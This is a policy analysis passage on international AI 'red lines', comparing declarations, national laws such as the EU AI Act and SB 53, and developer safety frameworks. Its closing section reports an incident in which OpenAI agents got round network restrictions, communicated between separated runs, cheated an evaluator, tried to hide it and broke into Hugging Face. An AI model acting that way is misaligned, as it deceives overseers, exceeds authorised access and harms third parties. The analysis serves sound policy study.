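| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Both | Field |
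| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Companies only | Threshold, which each company chooses |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Only of human overseers | Yes | US | Conduct |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | No | No | Partly, as harm to democracy | No | US | Field |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Only for nuclear launch | Both | Conduct |
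| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | China | Field |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Both | Before the field |
| G7 digital ministers, 2026 | No | No | Partly, as AI-generated media | No | US | Field |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Neither | Field, with proposals on checking |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither | Field, with partial agreement on checking |

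Only the convention can legally bind a government. No group of governments has agreed on a numerical threshold for any of the four harms.

### What China has proposed

China has signed some of these texts but not others, and its own documents help to explain why. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked governments to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, emphasising the need to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. These positions fit the Paris statement of 2025 better than a text on frontier model testing drafted by a few Western governments and companies.

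The 2023 initiative warns against using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also asks governments to keep AI under human control and to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing it. Xi raised the issue of human control again when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

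China's more technical documents overlap more with Western concerns. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers false information, cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI. Chinese and British officials could therefore list much the same areas of risk.

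Governments would have more trouble agreeing on what conduct to prohibit. To a Canadian official, "manipulating public opinion" might mean a foreign government running thousands of fake accounts before an election. To a Chinese official, it could also include foreign criticism of the Communist Party. A ban on AI-assisted "interference in internal affairs" might therefore protect voters in one country but protect censorship in another. By contrast, it is hard to think of a political system that would treat helping a terrorist make a virus as free speech.

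China's preference for the UN doesn't fully explain why it stayed out of the September call, which asks UN members to explore a new institution. China may have preferred its own proposed organisation or objected to the clause on verification. Either reason would matter to negotiators, since the first concerns who hosts the talks and the second concerns whether anyone can check the result.

### Whether governments agree on four risks

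The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, gives the most optimistic reading of these texts in a report launched in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Free Press Journal, the group claims that governments broadly agree that four risks need urgent attention: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or defence systems, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale misinformation and manipulation, and autonomous systems that people cannot control.

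The Bletchley Declaration supports this claim almost exactly. It covers all four fields, and both the United States and China signed it. The claim has been true since 2023 if it means only that many governments have acknowledged these dangers.

None of the later texts covers all four harms. Of the nine that governments signed, three name cyberattacks, three name biological or chemical weapons, and four name loss of control in general. The United States and China have endorsed only two joint texts since Bletchley. One concerns nuclear launch, and the other names no specific harm.

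Of the four harms, manipulation has the weakest agreement among governments. They named it but not weapons at the 2025 Paris summit, then did the reverse in the 2026 Paris Call. Six governments signed both texts: Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway. They were presumably still worried about disinformation in 2026, but probably left manipulation out because the Call was about frontier models and was easier to finish without an argument over speech.

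This is also a reason not to read too much into the gaps in the table. They show that governments have not repeated their 2023 agreement in a joint text, let alone made it more precise. But a government that signs a text about elections may still care about pathogens, and we can't tell from the table what officials would accept if asked about all four risks at once.

The Strategic Foresight Group recommends a duty to report serious incidents, including stolen model weights and failures of biological safeguards, within about 72 hours. Governments would have to agree on which conduct counts and what triggers a report, so broad agreement on the four fields would be only the start of the negotiation.

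### Whether the talks brought progress

AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses AI's effects on society, reached a much harsher verdict in a report on 10 November 2026. It concluded that international consultations on AI safety had brought no progress, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The headline refers to a five-year cycle of talks, but the summits began only in 2023. Five years is the time since AI100's previous report.

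The project's complaints imply that only rules that change what the leading powers do would count as progress. Its analysts object that declarations have no legal force, have no effect as norms, and appear piecemeal, and that attention has moved from safety to economic benefits. They also criticise the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and think that effective rules depend on cooperation between the two.

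By that standard they are mostly right. The best evidence is the promise ministers made in Seoul. They wanted threshold proposals before February 2025, but the Paris Call still had no thresholds 21 months after that date.

The claim that these agreements had "no effect as norms" goes too far. After Seoul, companies in several countries published or updated frontier safety policies, and regulators can now hold developers to them. The Council of Europe's convention is also a treaty, although it leaves much to each government. AI100 published its report the day after the Paris meeting, so its analysts could hardly have considered what was agreed there.

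A less demanding measure is how precisely governments describe the harms. Their wording went from "biotechnology" in 2023 to assistance with specified weapons in 2024, then became vaguer for two years. The Paris Call mentioned weapons and loss of control again, but it had the support of nine governments, compared with 28 for Bletchley, and lacked the United States and China, the two that AI100 considers essential. Both are members of the G20, and Britain plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews.

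## What national laws and company policies already forbid

Diplomats might not need to write a list of the worst AI harms from scratch. If many countries already ban the same AI behaviour, and developers have promised not to release models capable of it, a treaty could copy the common wording. Domestic rules are also better evidence of what a government will accept than joint declarations are, because breaking them may lead to a fine.

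### 127 prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

The best test of this idea is the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Kenya and Switzerland. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, and accepted only the authoritative text of a rule. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. They found 101 such documents.

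They also recorded every search that found nothing, so a blank in their data means somebody searched. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. Language models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher compared each of those with the original text.

The mapping covers only countries without a frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. It also leaves out military and national security rules, many of which governments never publish. It therefore can't show what the two most important countries forbid, or whether anyone has banned autonomous weapons.

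Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, whose prohibitions are mostly phrased as what a system "should" not do. No prohibition in the sample sets a capability threshold, so a model could not break any of these rules by failing a test.

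Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Legislators mostly banned things that existing criminal or online safety law already covered in some form. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions deal with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

The gap on weapons is less alarming than it looks because the mapping excludes general laws unless their text extends to AI. In Britain, for example, developing a biological weapon has been a crime since 1974, whether the criminal learns the method from a chatbot or a textbook. But most countries lack a rule for AI developers, who could probably release an untested model without breaking any law on weapons.

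The prohibitions also overlap only partly with campaigners' lists. The seven domains from the Athens Roundtable's London session cover 54 per cent of the prohibitions, even though the mapping excludes one of the seven, autonomous weapons. The Global Call's six domains cover 43 per cent, mainly because they omit human rights and justice, which covers twelve prohibitions on surveillance and three on AI systems that displace judges. Critics who say the shorter list ignores surveillance can therefore point out that binding laws already prohibit some of it.

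### One escaped system under four rules

A treaty would be easiest to write if countries had banned the same conduct in similar words. They are far from this on loss of control, for example, where the four approaches that Schwab and colleagues found would treat the same event differently.

Suppose an AI system copies itself to an outside server without permission, does nothing else, and makes no attempt to hide the copy.

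- In New South Wales, whose framework looks for limits on self-replication, an assessor would treat this as a failure.
- In the United Arab Emirates, the ethics texts rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. This system has done neither.
- In India, the answer would depend on whether copying itself was a "critical" action that needed human approval.
- In the European Union, the code of practice would direct attention to the developer, and whether it should have gone ahead with the model at all.

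All four governments could sincerely say they already have a rule on loss of control. But a negotiator who tried to merge the rules would have to choose between them, and would again have to define the conduct.

The rules also differ in how firmly they bind. Almost all the prohibitions in the EU and Brazil use language such as "shall not". Rules in Japan and Taiwan mostly require steps to reduce a harm, so a company that takes those steps has complied even if the harm occurs.

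The strictest bans have the weakest provisions for monitoring. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no way to detect a breach, often because they are in criminal statutes or ethics charters that rely on complaints. Only about eight prohibitions in the whole sample specify a monitor other than the party they restrict.

### The EU's ten banned practices

The European Union has the most developed list of bans in the sample. Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025, according to the copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and lawmakers have since added two more. In simplified form, the ten are:

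- covertly or deceptively manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation to distort their behaviour harmfully
- social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV
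- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions
- generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent
- generating child sexual abuse material

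Few of these are red lines in the strict sense, because most don't apply in all circumstances. Schwab and colleagues count 90 per cent of the EU's prohibitions as conditional. For example, police may use live identification to look for a kidnapping victim, prevent an imminent terrorist attack, or find a suspect in certain serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start immediately and apply for approval within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to allow any of this, so a camera system could be legal in one EU country and illegal in another.

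The exceptions help explain how 27 countries agreed on the list. For example, the ban on predictive policing does not cover software that supports an officer's assessment when objective facts already link someone to a crime, or software used only to decide where to send patrols. If negotiators had insisted on banning those uses too, they might not have secured any ban.

### How lawmakers wrote the newest ban

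The two additions followed an international outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, which briefly let users make sexualised fake images of real people, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

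The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats providers and users differently. A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks the law by selling a system without reasonable safeguards if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it without significant modification. A user breaks the law only by using a system in order to make them.

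Suppose a company sells an image generator to fashion shops, and a customer finds that a slightly reworded request produces nude pictures of his neighbour. If the rewording works repeatedly and the company has done little to stop it, both the company and the customer are in breach. If the customer had to retrain the model to get the pictures, he is still in breach, but the company probably isn't.

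This ban falls between a use ban and a capability ban. According to the recitals, which explain the law, it should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Police investigators and safety testers are also exempt for child abuse material where national law gives them a defence. A rule on weapons could use the same structure, allowing a model to contain some knowledge of virology provided that its safeguards reliably stop it from helping an attacker. But the recitals accept safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of a prohibited image, and a single failure matters far more when it involves a pathogen.

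Even this ban would probably not have prohibited some of the images that caused the outcry, such as fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The new law does not cover realistic, partially nude images that leave intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity, because lawmakers wanted to protect clothing and medical applications.

A precise ban also has to be enforced. According to UA.News, the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, and the appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission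 immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, and that companies risk fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still in draft and open for comment until January 2027.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing the list. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The Act does apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, under the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026). A government that considers a practice unacceptable everywhere should find it hard to justify letting its companies sell the tools for it abroad.

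### The EU's other list

Article 5 does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The EU deals with these in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess if they sign its safety chapter:

- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

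These are almost the same four risks that the Strategic Foresight Group believes governments agree on. But the code does not ban anything outright. A signatory has to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model, and reduce the risk where necessary. It must not proceed if the risk remains too high.

The EU therefore has one list much like the one that supporters of short lists want, and another much closer to what their critics want. It prohibits social scoring and emotion recognition at school, but only requires companies to manage the risk of a pandemic. This difference makes some sense, because nobody needs to sell emotion detectors to schools, whereas a model that might help a terrorist may also help a hospital. But the prohibitions, which are the part of European law most like a red line, cover few of the harms for which campaigners most want one.

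The code's legal position is also weak. Schwab and colleagues note that companies may rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but only an official harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists for general-purpose models. In 2026 lawmakers also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so its details bind only the companies that sign. The Act still requires all developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but lets them decide much of how to do so.

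The code is also partly open to interpretation. Jackson and colleagues note that it asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the phrase, and that experts have not agreed on what it means.

Governments that use training compute to decide which models their rules cover have set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a model must also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not the equivalent duties in South Korea.

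### California and New York

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but two states have their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed at frontier developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Manipulation is not one of the listed behaviours.

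The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lowers the threshold to California's figure of more than 50 people and drops the ban on release.

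California and New York are the clearest case of two legislatures settling on the same numerical thresholds, and they now largely agree on what counts as a catastrophe. But the compromise left neither state with a ban on releasing a model that might cause one. Both mainly require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Reports are due within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California.

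The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Lawmakers have set the heaviest fines for the harms that are easiest to define. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €700 million for selling a nudification app in the EU, but no more than $1 million for failing to report a catastrophic incident in California.

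### What five developers have named

Since both states ask developers to write and publish their own frameworks, the companies decide much of what the laws require in practice. Five frontier safety policies are reasonably representative: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, and the framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese developer, with the consultancy Concordia AI. Developers revise these documents often, so the comparison applies only to these versions.

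| Developer | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Runaway AI research or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No formal level | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five have a formal level for biological or chemical weapons. Four have one for cyberattacks, and four have one for some form of runaway AI research or loss of control. Only Google DeepMind and the Shanghai laboratory include manipulation, the harm governments agreed on least.

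None of the five frameworks deals with child sexual abuse material. Companies usually forbid it in their terms of use instead, alongside fraud and harassment. Much like the EU, they have separate rules for customers' conduct and for catastrophes.

The overlap on biology is real. OpenAI and Anthropic even divide the risk at roughly the same points:

- OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's CB-1 is similar, covering significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them.
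- OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making one without people. Anthropic's CB-2 covers significant help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

A diplomat could draft a two-step rule from these policies, with one level for known weapons and another for new ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic define the levels differently, so a model could cross one company's line and not the other's. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021 and includes full automation in its higher level, while Anthropic puts more weight on the scale of the damage.

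### What happens when a model reaches the line

The companies promise different things when a model reaches one of these levels. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and that a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Meta says it will not release a model it rates as high risk, and will stop developing one it rates as critical, until it has reduced the risk. Google DeepMind requires a review of the safety case before release. The Shanghai laboratory strengthens safeguards and restricts use at its "yellow lines", and suspends development or deployment at its "red lines".

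Meta's promise depends on an unusual definition of critical risk. The model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, meaning that an attacker could not achieve it with existing tools. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could reasonably argue that its own did not uniquely enable the outcome.

Other developers have more openly made their promises conditional on what rivals do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI formally tracks.

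Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

This follows the same logic as the example of the two invented developers, Alder and Birch. A company that stops alone may lose its position without making anybody safer. An honest conditional promise, though easy to criticise, may also be better than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure.

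Each company decides for itself when the condition applies. Suppose a developer releases a model that it rates below its own danger threshold, but OpenAI rates the same model High. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards on the grounds that a rival had released a high-risk system without proper ones, even though the rival believed it had done nothing wrong. A shared definition would keep one company from accidentally freeing another from its promises, though it would not stop companies from racing.

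### What countries could fix on their own

Existing rules could therefore supply part of a common list. Child sexual abuse material is the strongest candidate, since many countries already ban it, and the new European text will provide a tested model for companies' duties once courts have applied it. For biological and chemical weapons, the best source is company policies, which describe the harm in fairly similar terms but which companies can change at will. Cyberattacks are in a similar position. Loss of control is described in many different ways, with little agreement among them.

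Schwab and colleagues argue that governments need not wait for an international agreement to close gaps in their own laws. The most obvious gap is in reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions studied have no duty of their own to report serious incidents. The researchers found 27 provisions on reporting in total, but only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of those are European, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. A parliament could add a deadline and a fine to an existing duty on its own.

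Evaluation has a similar gap, since outside the EU no evaluation body in the sample can act on its findings. Giving a body that power would not require a treaty either, though a small country might still struggle to make a foreign developer cooperate.

But these repairs alone would not produce a common list. The researchers also judge that tighter definitions that work internationally, including of the capabilities that red lines would prohibit, would do more to align countries' rules than any single new law.

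## Turning a named harm into a limit that can be tested

Before a regulator can enforce a tighter definition, somebody has to decide what to measure and how much is too much. Among the harms on most lists, researchers have run a laboratory trial on AI help with biology and large experiments on persuasion, but they have no obvious quantity to measure for loss of control.

### How much help is too much

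The most direct way to measure CBRN uplift is to give an AI system to some novices but not to others, then count how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. One group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

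The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Almost everyone in both groups failed, so a difference of one person is very weak evidence about the effect of AI.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, which suggests that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

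That interval runs from making novices worse to more than doubling their success. Suppose a treaty set its limit at a doubling. The verdict on these models would depend on who had to prove what:

| Rule | Verdict on the mid-2025 models |
|---|---|
| A regulator can block a model only by showing that it at least doubles success | Release |
| A developer can release a model only by showing that it less than doubles success | Block |
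| A developer can release a model only by showing that it less than triples success | Release |

The first two rules use the same number and the same evidence but produce opposite results, so two governments could agree that doubling is intolerable and still disagree about whether to allow a model. The scientists in Beijing would presumably prefer the second rule, because they put the burden of proof on developers.

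A larger trial would narrow the interval. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. That is more than four times as many people as in this trial, and all of them would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. Developers might well release new models before the researchers published. The 2025 trial already has this problem, since it cannot show whether the models on sale in December 2026 are within the limit.

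Written tests are much quicker than laboratory trials, but they measure something else. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already beat experts on some biology benchmarks. Yet people in the trial struggled to get accurate answers for the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. These models might have exceeded a limit based on written tests while staying within one based on laboratory work.

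The trial tested novices working alone, so its results provide little evidence about how much a model would help a trained microbiologist or a well-funded group.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable's London session found it hard to define "material" manipulation and saw how hard it would be to prove that an AI system had caused a specific psychological harm. A large study from June 2026 helps with the definition but much less with proving causation.

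*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

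| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (second experiment) | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. To help them, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them to do research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

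Some participants in London wanted to prohibit the deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities. Read literally, that would cover models already on sale. But these participants were worried about persuasion through behavioural targeting or psychological profiling, whereas the AI in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues seems to have beaten coached debaters by supplying more information, faster. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The prohibition the participants had in mind might therefore not cover these models.

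Choosing a number doesn't solve this. A limit of 10 points would catch the AI at full speed but not the slowed version, which moved people by just under 10. A limit of 8 points would catch both, but it would also classify a good human debater's performance as manipulation. Either limit would treat a change of mind caused by true facts the same as one caused by lies.

The London participants suggested a better way to distinguish manipulation, by looking for hidden loyalty, where a system secretly serves its provider instead of its user. Hidden loyalty is closer to what most people mean by manipulation, but it is much harder to detect than a shift in opinion.

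Proving that an AI caused a harm is a separate problem. Hackenburg and colleagues could show that AI changed people's minds because they had a comparison group, which a court considering one person's breakdown does not have.

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people have a certain kind of breakdown each year, but 13 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot do. If the users are otherwise similar to everyone else, the chatbot accounts for three of the 13 cases, or about 23 per cent. None of the 13 people could show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their breakdown, even though it harmed three of them. A rule that required such proof in each case would never hold the company responsible.

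Some companies ask for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts. Several London participants replied that psychological effects vary between people and often appear late, so governments that wait for such evidence might never deal with the harm. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the same problem for AI policy in general. By the time policymakers have enough data, the technology may have changed, a problem the UN's scientific panel calls an "evidence dilemma".

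This is a good argument against demanding proof of individual harm, but a weaker one for an immediate ban. If nobody can measure an effect, nobody can tell whether a developer has complied or whether the ban has helped. Governments could instead require companies to produce the evidence. The London participants proposed compulsory monitoring after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) recommends real-world trials of mental-health effects, with a cautious rollout like that of a new medicine. A company could offer a companion chatbot to a randomly chosen 1 per cent of customers, compare them with people on the waiting list, and stop if the chatbot users were doing worse.

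### No obvious place to stop

The Beijing scientists wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human approval and assistance. Participants in London pointed out that AI systems already help train and improve other AI systems. Because this happens by degrees, they thought any limit would look arbitrary and cause arguments.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a research project instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

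- AI does 50 per cent: twice as fast
- AI does 75 per cent: 4 times
- AI does 90 per cent: 10 times
- AI does 95 per cent: 20 times
- AI does 99 per cent: 100 times

The curve has no sharp bend to mark where ordinary assistance becomes runaway research. The speed doubles as the share rises from zero to 50 per cent, and it also doubles between 90 and 95 per cent. When the share is high, a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the calculated speed.

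Negotiators would also have to decide which share to measure. If AI wrote 95 per cent of a company's code, ran 80 per cent of its experiments and made 10 per cent of the decisions about what to try next, the company could truthfully report any of these figures.

An arbitrary limit can still be useful. In the example of Alder and Birch, the two developers gained from reading a rule the same way, even if the rule was imperfect. But an arbitrary number is hard to defend, because any company about to reach it will ask why it could not be slightly higher.

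Limits based on training compute have a clear number but become weaker over time, as the London participants also noted. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. Three years after governments set a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with just under that amount could do what would have taken nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the limit was set.

One way to avoid the problem is to limit what a system can access. The London participants discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial and cloud computing services. An inspector can check whether a model has been given a password far more easily than whether it does 90 per cent of the research. The participants accepted that a capable model might get round such restrictions, for example by persuading a person to act for it.

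Another option is to replace the single limit with several. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes warning levels for loss of control, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms). A regulator could require a report at one level, an outside review at the next and a pause at a higher one. People would still argue about the boundaries, but each boundary would matter less.

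### Whether the July break-in crossed a line

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, gives a general account. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

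Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it for days, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, and two other developers then disclosed their own incidents, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts.

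The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of changes to its public models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

The table applies five sets of tests to these facts. They come from the IDAIS Beijing statement, the definition of loss of control in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), California's SB 53, the OECD and the EU. The wording for SB 53 comes from the summary by Jackson and colleagues, and the OECD and EU entries are paraphrases.

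| Test | What decides the case | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, replication | Copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | No, on public evidence | The weights stayed on OpenAI's computers |
| Beijing, power-seeking | Acting to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Probably | The agents gained access that nobody had authorised |
| Beijing, weapons | Helping to "design weapons of mass destruction" | No | The incident did not involve such weapons |
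| Beijing, cyberattacks | Being able to cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Probably | The agents attacked a real company without direction |
| Beijing, deception | Being able to "consistently" mislead designers or regulators | Unclear | They tried to hide their cheating, but people found out |
| UN panel, loss of control | People "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" the system | Arguably, for a few days | OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing |
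| OECD, serious incident | Serious harm to property, among other harms | Probably not | The disclosed damage was limited |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | Not by the event itself | Nobody reported damage anywhere near this |
| EU Code of Practice | The level of risk that the developer decided to accept | Impossible to say from outside | The developer sets the level |

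The Beijing line on cyberattacks applies to what a system is "able to" do, so it doesn't matter that Hugging Face escaped serious losses. The agents showed that they could attack a real company on their own. With the burden of proof on developers, OpenAI would have to show that its agents could not have done much worse.

The UN panel's definition is harder to apply. It uses the word "or", so a failure to constrain a system is enough even if people later stop it. The agents were outside their limits for days before OpenAI noticed, but an ordinary security failure would also fit that description. The panel says the default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control and does not say that control was lost.

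The panel's graver concern is how developers train agents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that "all three" conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.

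The OECD's incident monitor classifies the break-in as an "AI Incident" with economic and reputational harm. An AI system generated that label, which is not the OECD's official view. To count as a *serious* incident, the break-in would have to involve serious harm, and the evidence for that is weak.

California's law covers this kind of conduct, but the damage from the break-in falls far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe. The law concerns foreseeable risks, though, so the break-in could still be evidence that a similar model might cause one.

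Under the EU's code, an outsider who knew every detail of the break-in still could not judge it without knowing how much risk the developer had decided to accept.

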